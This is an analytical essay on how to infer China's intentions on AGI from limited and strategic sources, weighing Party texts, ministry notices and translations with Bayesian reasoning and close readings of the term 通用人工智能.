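# Inferring China's intentions on advanced AI from limited and strategic sources

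## The question and what would count as an answer

China's government, companies and research institutes invest heavily in artificial intelligence, and analysts disagree about what the country's leaders want from it. They disagree most about advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier. This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. Some analysts infer that Beijing is racing to build such systems. Others think the government mostly wants useful software and robots in factories, hospitals and offices. Both groups rely on published plans, summaries of closed meetings, speeches, budgets and observed conduct, and Chinese officials produce much of that material with an audience in mind.

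In Washington, the question is usually raised as a claim about what China would do. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that advocates of an American push most often say China "would race anyway", so diplomacy to prevent a race is not worth trying. In September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). People who want a slowdown also hold versions of the claim. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct", and his *We Must Pace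 the Frontier* (2026) presents his slower pace as one that keeps the American lead. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replies that the refrain "if we slow down, China won't" has no basis in fact.

Who is right matters for American policy. If China races regardless, American restraint won't make China hold back, and the United States gives up part of its lead for whatever safety it gains at home. If China races in response, the American effort to stay ahead helps cause the race it aims to win. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare, and Mateusz warns that the programme could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.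 Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, grants that beating China would be easy if only one side were racing, and asks what the winner would do with the year or two before others caught up.

The claim that China will race regardless is not enough by itself to justify a policy. Someone could be certain of it and still oppose joining in because they think a race would leave both countries worse off.

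### What the words have to mean

Lead-seeking is US policy that aims to get or stay ahead of China in advanced AI, by speeding up at home, restricting China, or both. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the combination to the early 2020s, when policymakers supported American companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow China down, starting with the export controls of October 2022. Both policies are still in place. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. The two policies are worth separating because Beijing might respond to a chip ban by building its own chips,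 but respond quite differently to an American crash programme, or not at all.

"Race" is harder to define. In the sense relevant to the policy argument, a country is racing if it prioritizes being first or level at the AI frontier over cost, safety and other goals. Spending a lot of money is not enough. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races between the two countries, including one to innovate and one to integrate AI into the economy. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines. His account is compatible with China not racing for AGI, because much of what he describes is diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, and a government can push diffusion very hard while leaving others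 to reach the frontier first.

AGI has no agreed meaning either. Chan defines it as performance at or above the human level across most cognitive tasks. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has spoken of AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. Chinese laboratories tended to mean something "smart enough to do human work", according to the Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean general-purpose AI. So a founder in Hangzhou and a commissioner in Washington may mean different things when they say that AGI is being built in China.

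### Three hypotheses, and a fourth possibility

With those terms fixed, the positions in the debate come down to these:

1. China races regardless of US conduct.
2. China races in response to US conduct.
3. China is not racing for AGI.

If China is racing regardless of what the United States does, its effort should predate American attempts to gain a lead and hold steady when Washington eases off. Beijing should be concentrating chips, money and talent in a few very large projects at the expense of other goals. If China is racing in response, its effort should speed up after new export controls or an announced American AGI project and slow down when these recede, though with a delay, since a government won't immediately close a chip factory when the original reason for it has gone. If China is not racing for AGI, money and official attention should go mainly to applications, regulators should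 be willing to delay product launches, and state budgets should not match company founders' ambitions.

The United States has sought a lead for years, so China should be racing now whether it races regardless of American actions or in response to them. Proof that China is racing would therefore rule out the hypothesis that it is not, but it would not show which of the other two is true. American restraint could achieve something or nothing depending on which one is.

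The view that China is not racing also leaves open how China would respond to a harder American push. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", but this describes China under current American policy. Mateusz made two compatible judgments in early 2025, that China did not seem particularly eager to race for AI that could bring decisive strategic advantage, and that an American project might prompt it to launch a matching one.

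China's leaders may also have no settled intention. Mateusz observes that the Communist Party has stated no clear view on whether it would pursue AI of that decisive kind, and that AI is one of its many priorities. The leaders may have put off the decision, or may never have faced it in the terms Americans use. From outside, an undecided government would look much like one that is not racing, since it would fund several lines of research and publish texts that commit it to little. But it could still choose to race. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Qian, quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that China did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. Ball worried about what China might do if it became convinced, since latecomers pay more to catch up. If the leaders are undecided, part of the answer does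 not exist yet, and American conduct will help shape it.

### Who is meant by China

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* shows why this advice is sound. It presents a debate, as of early 2025, between a Believer who thinks China is racing for AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy, and then criticizes its own question for assuming "a monolith where none exists".

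The debate offers many examples. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, spoke of developing 通用人工智能. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, but the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives whose details focused on health care and urban management. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years, but Chinese state banks prefer safe, mature technology to speculative research. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said AGI was his firm's goal, while Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes leading state-funded institutes that are exploring routes to AGI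 other than large language models.

Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues that Chinese laboratories compete for survival far more than they coordinate, and that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He adds that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it believes critical national interests are at stake. DeepSeek has since become partly state-owned, according to the Center for China Analysis.

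The Party leadership matters most for the policy question, because only it could order a national mobilisation or hold everyone else to an agreement with Washington. But even if the leadership were indifferent, a few well-funded companies could pursue frontier AI on their own for as long as nobody stopped them. In that case, "China is racing" would describe the companies but not the Politburo. Applying evidence about one of these actors to another therefore requires an argument for why it applies.

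### Can, intends, would

People on both sides often conflate three questions: what China can do, what it intends now, and what it would do under a different American policy. ChinaTalk's debate is explicitly limited to the second.

In the debate, for example, the Skeptic points out that nobody in China is building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies are, and infers a lack of conviction. The Believer answers that export controls have kept the chips away and that China would build the clusters if it could. The Skeptic then cites an estimate of more than a million new AI chips in China in 2024, scattered across small, underused sites. These facts about capability can't establish what China intends until someone has settled how much the chip shortage limits what it can build. Chan's account has the same difficulty, since he traces the Chinese emphasis on efficiency partly to policy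 and partly to necessity.

It is even harder to infer what China would do about advanced AI if the United States did not seek a lead, because nobody can observe that counterfactual. Graylin disputes the claim that "China won't slow down" by citing China's heavy regulation of AI and a build-out of data centres far smaller than the American one. Both describe what China does while the United States is seeking a lead. They count against the claim that there is an all-out race now, but they do not show how Beijing would behave if America slowed.

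The opposing claim also conflates two things, racing and overtaking. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. If that is right and American companies stopped improving their models for six months, China would pull ahead just by keeping up its ordinary pace. (If Chinese progress depends much on learning from the outputs of American models, it would slow down too, and China might not pull ahead.) So Amodei could be correct that China would overtake a slower America even if no one in Beijing gives AGI special priority. In the ChinaTalk interview, he proposed widening the lead with export controls and using part of it to work on safety. This requires a large lead; his example was two years, of which six months might go to making systems safe. The controls also must not spur China on more than they hold it back, and whether they would is again a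 counterfactual question.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

No single document will settle any of this, so an answer has to take the form of a probability that moves as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. In its odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that China is racing, then sees a Party text that a racing government would be three times as likely to issue as one that isn't. The new odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If both kinds of government were equally likely to issue the text, the ratio would be 1, and the analyst would stay at 50% however striking the wording.

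ChinaTalk's debaters disagree about such a ratio. The Skeptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", and the Believer dismisses this as diplomatic talk meant to calm the Americans. The remark is evidence that China is not racing only if a racing government would be less likely to make it, and if the difference is slight, the evidence is weak.

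With three hypotheses, the rule applies to each pair. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of one third on each, then sees evidence that is three times as probable under either kind of racing as under no race. The probabilities become about 43% for racing regardless, 43% for racing in response and 14% for no race. The analyst is now 86% sure that China is racing but has learned nothing about whether American policy is the cause.

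A usable answer names an actor, a kind of AI and an American policy, and attaches a probability. "The Party leadership would probably give AGI priority over other goals even if Washington dropped its chip controls" includes all four, and evidence can raise or lower the probability. "China is determined to win" is too vague to assess this way because it doesn't specify a kind of AI, an American policy or a probability.

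### Texts and events

The arguments over Chinese intentions return again and again to a few texts and meetings.

- **2017:** In its national AI plan the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **April 2023:** The Politburo's readout, the official published summary of a closed meeting, called for the development of 通用人工智能. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the top leaders had not used the term before.
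- **August 2025:** The government issued its "AI+" policy for putting AI to work across the economy. It makes no direct reference to AGI, according to an essay in the online library Personal Learnings.
- **March 2026:** The new Five-Year Plan appeared. Chan notes that it makes "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous hardware, a target industry.
- **May, September and November 2026:** Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", by the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 19 November Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, as the state-run Global Times reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in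 military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists a fourth meeting as expected in Miami in December.

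## Choosing sources: who writes them, what authority they carry and what is missing

The same phrase can deserve very different weight in two Chinese documents, depending on who wrote them. The Politburo's use of a phrase tells officials across the country what the leadership wants them to attend to, while a start-up may use the same phrase to attract investors. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, reject the idea that the Party's secrecy leaves outsiders with nothing to read, since the Party, the state and the army publish many documents, speeches and commentaries. The difficulty is in sorting these by how much weight each deserves.

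### From the Central Committee to the procurement notice

The table runs roughly from the most authoritative kind of source to the least.

| Source | Who writes it, and for whom | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions | Drafting teams under the top leaders, for the whole Party and state | The agreed line, in general terms |
| Politburo readouts | Central staff, for officials and the public | What the leaders want known about a closed meeting |
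| Leaders' speeches | The leader and his staff, first for the people in the room | Priorities and reasoning, though the published text may be late and cut |
| State Council plans | The cabinet, for ministries and provinces | Goals, dates and who has to do what |
| Ministry notices and local plans | Officials, for companies and institutes | Tasks, numbers, sometimes money |
| *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* articles | Party editors, officials and invited experts, for Party members | How the Party wants its line understood, if the author has standing |
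| Think-tank papers | Researchers, for officials and each other | Arguments in circulation, which officials may ignore |
| Company statements | Founders and press offices, for investors, recruits and regulators | What a firm wants others to believe it is aiming at |
| Research papers | Scientists, for other scientists | What a laboratory works on |
| Procurement notices | Purchasing offices, for suppliers | What one institution is buying |

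A source with more authority isn't always better evidence. A Central Committee decision binds everyone, but its wording can be so general that it barely helps us choose between the three hypotheses. A procurement notice commits only one office, but it can be more informative because the office has to describe what it wants accurately to get the right machines.

Readouts need particular care because each government writes its own. Scobell and He point out that after a call between Trump and Xi in early February 2026, Trump listed Taiwan as one of a handful of subjects, while Chinese official media reported that Xi told him to handle arms sales with "extreme caution". Analysts also rely on readouts when the full text of a speech is unavailable. Xi gave a speech at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) explains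 that in such sessions an outside expert briefs the leaders on a chosen subject. The Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, paraphrases Xi's speech in passages that begin "Xi stressed" or "Xi pointed out". *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, often prints a leader's speech months or years later, and only in part, so the first foreign analyses usually rely on someone else's summary.

Articles in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, vary in weight. In February 2025 it printed Gao Wen's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* on page 9, as part of a series on Xi's thought. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes the article's description of AI as the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and reads it as race rhetoric. Gao once briefed Xi on AI, and the Party's editors accepted his text, so the view is at least permitted.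 But he directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner that stands to gain if the state spends more on computing. His article is good evidence of what a well-placed scientist tells the Party, but much weaker evidence of what the Politburo has decided.

Scobell and He recommend guarding against propaganda by comparing outlets meant for foreigners with those meant for readers at home, and they find that the two give consistent messages about priorities. The comparison can catch a reassuring line that officials use only abroad. It helps less with a line that the leadership wants everyone to believe, because the Party supervises both sets of outlets.

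### Following one phrase down the hierarchy

Chinese officials are supposed to turn the leadership's phrases into programmes, so an analyst can follow a phrase down from the top and see what each level does with it. The case most often cited in the AGI debate is the Politburo's mention of 通用人工智能 in April 2023, but some of the links between levels are weaker than the usual accounts suggest.

The Politburo usually discusses the economy at its annual April meeting, according to Caixin's *Politburo Set to Boost Focus on Consumption, Employment* (2023). The English readout of the 28 April 2023 meeting, Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), covers weak demand, foreign investment, housing, local government debt, Covid and the summer power supply. The leaders or their drafters gave AI one sentence, just after new-energy vehicles, calling for "attaching importance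 to artificial general intelligence", fostering innovation and warding off risks. Heide confirms in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the term was new in Politburo readouts, and notes that the 2017 national plan and the documents after it rarely mentioned general systems. Whether the term means AGI depends on how the Chinese is translated.

State newspapers then explained the phrase. ChinaTalk's Skeptic relies on a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later, which cited the meeting, separated specialized from general-purpose AI and described the general-purpose kind as in its "early stages". The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, describes a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June that may be the same article. The commentary predicts that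 AI will drive industrial change and lists office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses. But it was *People's Daily*'s second AI commentary in two weeks, and The Star does not mention the distinction between specialized and general-purpose AI, so the Skeptic may have meant a different article. The uses listed in the June commentary do fit his reading.

Heide reports that *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, quoted the Politburo and defined 通用人工智能 as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is much more than software that can handle several tasks. *People's Daily* has the higher rank, but an analyst who cites only its explanation has already chosen one interpretation over the other. The explanations may differ because the central leadership had given editors no definition to copy.

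Within weeks, the city of Beijing issued two plans, which Heide summarizes, describing the need for computing power as "urgent". The city would pool and subsidize computing through Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre, and give priority to teams building large models. It also proposed research on reasoning, AI agents, alternative routes to general systems and keeping models aligned with human intentions. Heide reads the plans as a clear shift towards the kind of work done at DeepMind and OpenAI. They are better evidence for the Believer than anything in the June commentary. But the city hosts many of the country's leading AI companies and institutes, and had its own reasons to want computing power for them.

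The last step usually cited is the August 2023 call from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which the Skeptic describes as a funding round with "just 1,024 GPUs". The original, MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), is a challenge call, in which the ministry publishes a list of tasks, companies and institutes volunteer, and the ministry selects up to five entrants in each field. Entrants have at most two years to finish. Outside assessors then test the results, and the ministry names up to three winners. The ministry offers no money of its own, but asks the provinces and other bodies that nominate entrants to help with policy, funds and resources. The notice does not cite the April Politburo meeting. Its opening line cites Xi's instructions on challenge calls, so the connection to the meeting rests on the shared phrase and the timing.

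The figure of 1,024 comes from an annex, *通用人工智能揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, which sets twelve tasks. The requirement is 不低于1024卡, "no fewer than 1,024 cards", so a company with a cluster ten times larger would also meet it. The annex also requires more than 500 petaflops in total (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) and, in a separate task, training chips of more than half a petaflop each. Multiplying 1,024 chips by half a petaflop gives 512 petaflops, so the two minimums match, and the drafters probably considered a cluster of about that size good enough. The lack of an upper limit weakens the Skeptic's argument, but a ministry in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have set a higher minimum.

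Other tasks in the annex call for language models at an advanced world level in both Chinese and English by 2025, along with trillion-parameter models that handle text, images and sound. They also call for AI to be used in at least ten manufacturing companies, and in public services, science and network security. The benchmark for success is leading foreign products, and none of the twelve tasks calls for a system that matches human abilities in every area. This looks like a plan to catch up with ChatGPT and put the results to use. The annex is some evidence that the ministry was not racing to build AGI in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the aims of the Politburo, whose members may never have seen it.

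Later documents show how much the phrase's meaning can change. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization kept it for its own challenge call, *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), which covers robotics, AI for science, spatial intelligence, swarms and brain-inspired computing. MIIT's own call that year, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), centres on AI for industry. Its application guide, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), still sets a frontier hardware target of training chips with at least 90% of the half-precision performance of the best foreign ones by 2027.

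The phrase 通用人工智能 returned to top-level government documents in March 2026. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), notes that the new Five-Year Plan encourages exploring "development pathways" towards it, while the government's annual work report leaves the term out. She infers that Beijing regards it as worth pursuing but not urgent. The comparison is fair because the two documents came out of the same legislative session and differ mainly in the period they cover. But an annual report has less room, and officials who leave something out of it haven't necessarily given it up.

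### What outsiders cannot see

None of these texts records a deliberation. The readout of April 2023 does not show who proposed the sentence on AI, whether anyone objected, or whether the members discussed it. ChinaTalk's Believer is sure the leaders talked about human-level AI, because everyone else was talking about it that spring. He may be right, but no public document can confirm it. Public sources also leave out classified programmes, including whatever the army is doing with advanced AI.

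Some of the sources in the lower rows of the table have also become harder to access from abroad. In March 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, told foreign universities that from 1 April it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. Its main journal collection stayed open. Around the same time, the financial-data company Wind restricted foreign clients' access to data, including details of company ownership. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese data had alarmed Beijing and contributed to the restrictions.

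The closures matter most to anyone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign that no project exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large secret AGI project would have a 60% chance of leaving some public trace, such as a tender or a cluster of dissertations. A search that finds nothing is then 0.4 times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't, so an analyst who began at even odds should lower the probability of a project to about 29%. If closed databases cut the chance of a trace to 20%, the same empty search lowers it only to 44%. The failure to find a Chinese Manhattan Project was therefore stronger evidence against one when there were more places to look. It is still stronger evidence against a huge project, which would need land, power and tens of thousands of chips, than against a small one.

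Foreign analysts can still easily reach mostly the material that Chinese officials and companies chose to publish. They therefore depend more on official language at a time when checking it against purchases and research would be useful.

### Who decides what gets translated

Most people who argue about Chinese intentions in English can't read the originals, so they see only what someone has chosen to translate. For decades the US government did much of the translation. Its monitoring service, founded in 1941, translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers in bulk, including a great deal of routine material, and outsiders could subscribe through World News Connection. Public access ended on the last day of 2013, though government analysts kept theirs.

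Smaller groups have filled part of the gap, choosing individual items to translate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates documents on technologies that matter for security. DigiChina, at Stanford, focuses on digital policy and law. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translates military texts, including Chinese textbooks on strategy. Newsletter editors choose what they expect subscribers to care about. The English version of Gao's article came from one such newsletter, Sinocism.

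These criteria also admit texts that are not alarming. CSET translated MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), a dry call for faster and more energy-efficient data centres. When DigiChina asked specialists what stood out in the new Five-Year Plan, CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, wrote about the poor connection between Chinese universities and companies. But a group with a security remit will look for documents relevant to security, and readers will share the striking ones.

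Whoever summarises a source also chooses what to put first. The official headline on the April 2025 study session leads with self-reliance, an orientation towards applications and "healthy and orderly development". The introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) begins with the importance of achieving superiority in AI. That summary is accurate, because Xi did speak of seizing the initiative and winning an advantage, but someone who reads only the introduction gets a different first impression from a Chinese reader who reads only the headline.

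Distortion of this kind is a selection effect: the evidence that people see is not a fair sample of the evidence that exists. It can be large even when every translation is perfect. Take 1,000 Chinese articles on AI, of which 5%, or 50, urge the country to race. Suppose translators pick up 20% of those and 2% of the rest, so that an article urging a race is ten times as likely to appear in English. English readers then see 10 articles that urge a race and 19 that do not. The general formula is:

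share seen = (0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%

If texts expressing a hawkish view are ten times as likely to be circulated as other texts, a view held by one Chinese author in twenty would seem to be held by about one in three. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and with a factor of three the apparent share would be about 14%. Doves can create the opposite impression by circulating every warning about loss of control from a Chinese scientist.

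The remedy is to ask how a document reached the reader. An analyst who searches for belligerent articles and finds one learns only that such an article exists, and China publishes so much that one would exist under any of the three hypotheses. Choosing the sample in advance is more informative. The analyst could, for example, take every Politburo readout over five years, or every AI notice from one ministry, and count how many contain the theme.

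### Tracing a claim to its first appearance

A claim can also gain authority as it travels. Two cases from the study of Chinese weapons show how, and both reached Washington.

The Pentagon's 2003 and 2004 reports to Congress on Chinese military power included a story that China was developing a "parasitic satellite", a tiny device that would attach itself to an enemy satellite and disable it on command. The source was a Hong Kong newspaper article from January 2001. In *A Military Intelligence Failure?* (2004), Gregory Kulacki and David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists found that the newspaper had copied the story from the website of a self-described military enthusiast in China, who had posted it among other tales of secret weapons the autumn before the article appeared.

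The second case concerns nuclear warheads. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown, presented a study of the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. He and his students had gone through a mass of Chinese material, and he suggested that the arsenal might hold up to 3,000 warheads, when most outside estimates were in the low hundreds. Kulacki and other specialists traced the high figure to old internet posts with no evidence that anyone could check. The tunnels were real, but their length doesn't show how many warheads are inside. Even after a rapid build-up, the Pentagon's estimate for 2024 was only a little over 600.

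Kulacki's method requires patience and some knowledge of Chinese. He took each citation, found the document it named, looked for that document's own source, and continued until he reached someone who could have known the fact or could find no earlier source. Applied to the 2023 AI case, the same procedure takes an hour and shows that "just 1,024 GPUs" was originally "no fewer than 1,024 cards". That error was far smaller than the other two, and it favoured the dovish view.

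Tracing reports to their original source also keeps an analyst from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three reports each seem three times as likely to appear if China is racing to build advanced AI as if it is not. If the reports are independent, an analyst who starts from even odds may multiply the ratios (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) and reach a 96% probability that China is racing. If all three copied the same web page, they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of at most 3, and the probability should be no higher than 75%.

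## Checking the translation of key terms

An English reader who has traced a Chinese document to its original still needs to establish what its key terms mean. In the AGI debate, the contested term is 通用人工智能. 通用 (*tongyong*) means general or all-purpose (General Motors is 通用汽车 in Chinese), 人工 (*rengong*) means man-made, and 智能 (*zhineng*) means intelligence. Translated in that order, the words give "general artificial intelligence", which sounds like AI with many uses. The English phrase "artificial general intelligence" puts "general" next to "intelligence", which suggests a machine that reproduces the general intelligence people have.

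The history of the Chinese term 通用人工智能 suggests that it means the same thing as "AGI", not something more modest, despite its different word order. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing as AGI. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order and kept "AGI" only because people might misunderstand "GAI".

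Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents. They say the Chinese term and "AGI" are interchangeable, and that "AGI" often appears in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that both countries are talking about "the same endgame". Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, disagrees about official texts. He thinks the term means something closer to "general-purpose AI" in the few policy documents that contain it.

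Both claims could be true, because they may describe different writers. Scientists and journalists publish far more than the State Council does, so a pattern across thousands of documents may fit their usage well but the State Council's badly. The origin of a term also doesn't determine how officials use it twenty years later. And even if the two terms mean exactly the same thing, the people who use them can still want different things from the technology.

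### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the national AI plan, is a good test because the term appears in it only once. It comes in a box of research topics in basic theory, at the end of an entry on "big data intelligence":

> 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论

The best-known English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy. Chan has also translated the phrase, as has the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which argues for the hawkish view.

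| Source | Rendering |
|---|---|
| DigiChina | "data-driven common AI data models and theories" |
| Chan | "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" |
| Jamestown Foundation | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |

The choice of translation doesn't match the writers' views of China's intentions. Chan translates the term as "AGI" but argues that a single passing mention shows little interest in it. The Jamestown article uses the more literal phrase but treats it as the start of a national AGI programme.

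DigiChina's version mistranslates 数学, which means "mathematical", as "data". Its "common AI" shouldn't be taken as a considered judgement that the drafters didn't mean AGI, because the translators didn't consistently use the usual English names for technical terms. In the same box, they translated 深度强化学习, the standard Chinese for deep reinforcement learning, as "deep intensive learning".

The phrase can also be read another way, because Chinese doesn't mark which noun an adjective modifies in a phrase like this. 通用 could modify 人工智能, giving "mathematical models of general AI", or it could modify the word for models, giving "general mathematical models of AI". If the drafters meant the second, the phrase doesn't refer to a general kind of AI.

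The plan also uses 通用 in at least five other places, to describe chips, software platforms, a computing architecture, computing methods for swarms, and standards shared by military and civilian users. In each case it means "for general or common use". This favours the translation "general-purpose", but only moderately, because a fixed technical term can have a meaning that its parts don't have elsewhere.

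The Jamestown article also reads another phrase in the plan, 强泛化能力 ("strong generalization capabilities"), as making generalizable intelligence a core research target. But the phrase comes from a passage on machine learning theory, where generalization ordinarily means performing well on data that a system hasn't seen in training, which even a spam filter needs to do. Later the article says that policy in 2017 and 2018 didn't go as far as using the term 通用人工智能, although it has already quoted the plan using it. Translating the same characters as "general artificial intelligence" in one place and "AGI" in another makes such a contradiction easy to miss.

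Another article, whose title begins *No, the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan*, argues that building AGI was not among the plan's goals and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. The first claim is right under either translation, because the phrase appears in a list of theories to research and not in the section that sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. For 2030, that section calls for breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence.

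The drafters did write about human-level abilities elsewhere, in a passage that a search for 通用人工智能 won't find. They called for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). By "hybrid" they meant people and machines working together, so this isn't AGI in the usual sense. But the passage shows that knowing what one term means isn't enough to determine how ambitious the whole plan was.

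### The clause in the 2026 plan

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages innovation in multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence, and then adds:

> 探索通用人工智能发展路径

A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translated this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Under the rival translations, the phrase means either "explore pathways to AGI" or "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI".

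The first of these fits the sentence slightly better, because telling people to explore paths towards something makes more sense if they don't have it yet. Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose AI in 2026, and the drafters had just listed multimodal systems and agents, which are examples of it. But 发展路径 can also mean how an existing industry should grow, so the argument isn't decisive.

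Usage had also changed by then. In 2017 a drafter could have put 通用 and 人工智能 together without thinking of AGI. By 2026 anyone drafting AI policy in Beijing would have known what Chinese founders meant by 通用人工智能. On balance, the 2026 clause more likely refers to AGI, and the 2017 phrase more likely refers to general-purpose AI or general mathematical models.

The discussion under the forum post shows what happens when people apply a translation from one document to another. The author presented the clause as a declaration about AGI. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and linked to the article on the 2017 plan, and the author answered, "Certainly changes things." The comment should have changed the author's view less than it did, because an argument about a list of research topics in 2017 doesn't automatically apply to a plan written nine years later. After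 talking to the person who had first pointed out the clause, the author added that a five-year plan usually feeds into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so a phrase in it can direct resources in a way the 2017 mention couldn't.

The verb 探索 ("explore") matters at least as much as the noun, because an instruction to explore doesn't commit anyone to a date or a result. Even if the drafters had written "AGI" in English letters, they would only have told people to look for a route to it.

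### How the writers explain themselves

The easiest check is to look for English in the Chinese text. When a scientist writes "AGI" in brackets after 通用人工智能, there is little doubt about the intended translation. Company founders often use only the English acronym. Chan quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying 我们目的地是AGI, "our destination is AGI". Eddie Wu of Alibaba also used the acronym and defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities.

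The absence of "AGI" in brackets is much weaker evidence in an official text. The 2017 plan uses 人工智能 throughout and never uses even "AI" in Latin letters, so "AGI" would have been unlikely to appear whatever meaning was intended.

Among official explanations of the term, doves often cite the *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo's use of it in 2023. The article contrasts general AI with specialized AI, which fits the translation "general-purpose". But the passage that Chan quotes also says that general AI is 又称强人工智能, "also known as strong AI", and can draw inferences as people do. "Strong AI" is an older name for machines with human-like intelligence, so the article partly supports the hawks too. Its example is more modest, a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. A reader in 2026 might recognize this as a good commercial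 chatbot. Whoever wrote the article probably didn't separate general-purpose AI from human-like AI as sharply as foreign analysts do.

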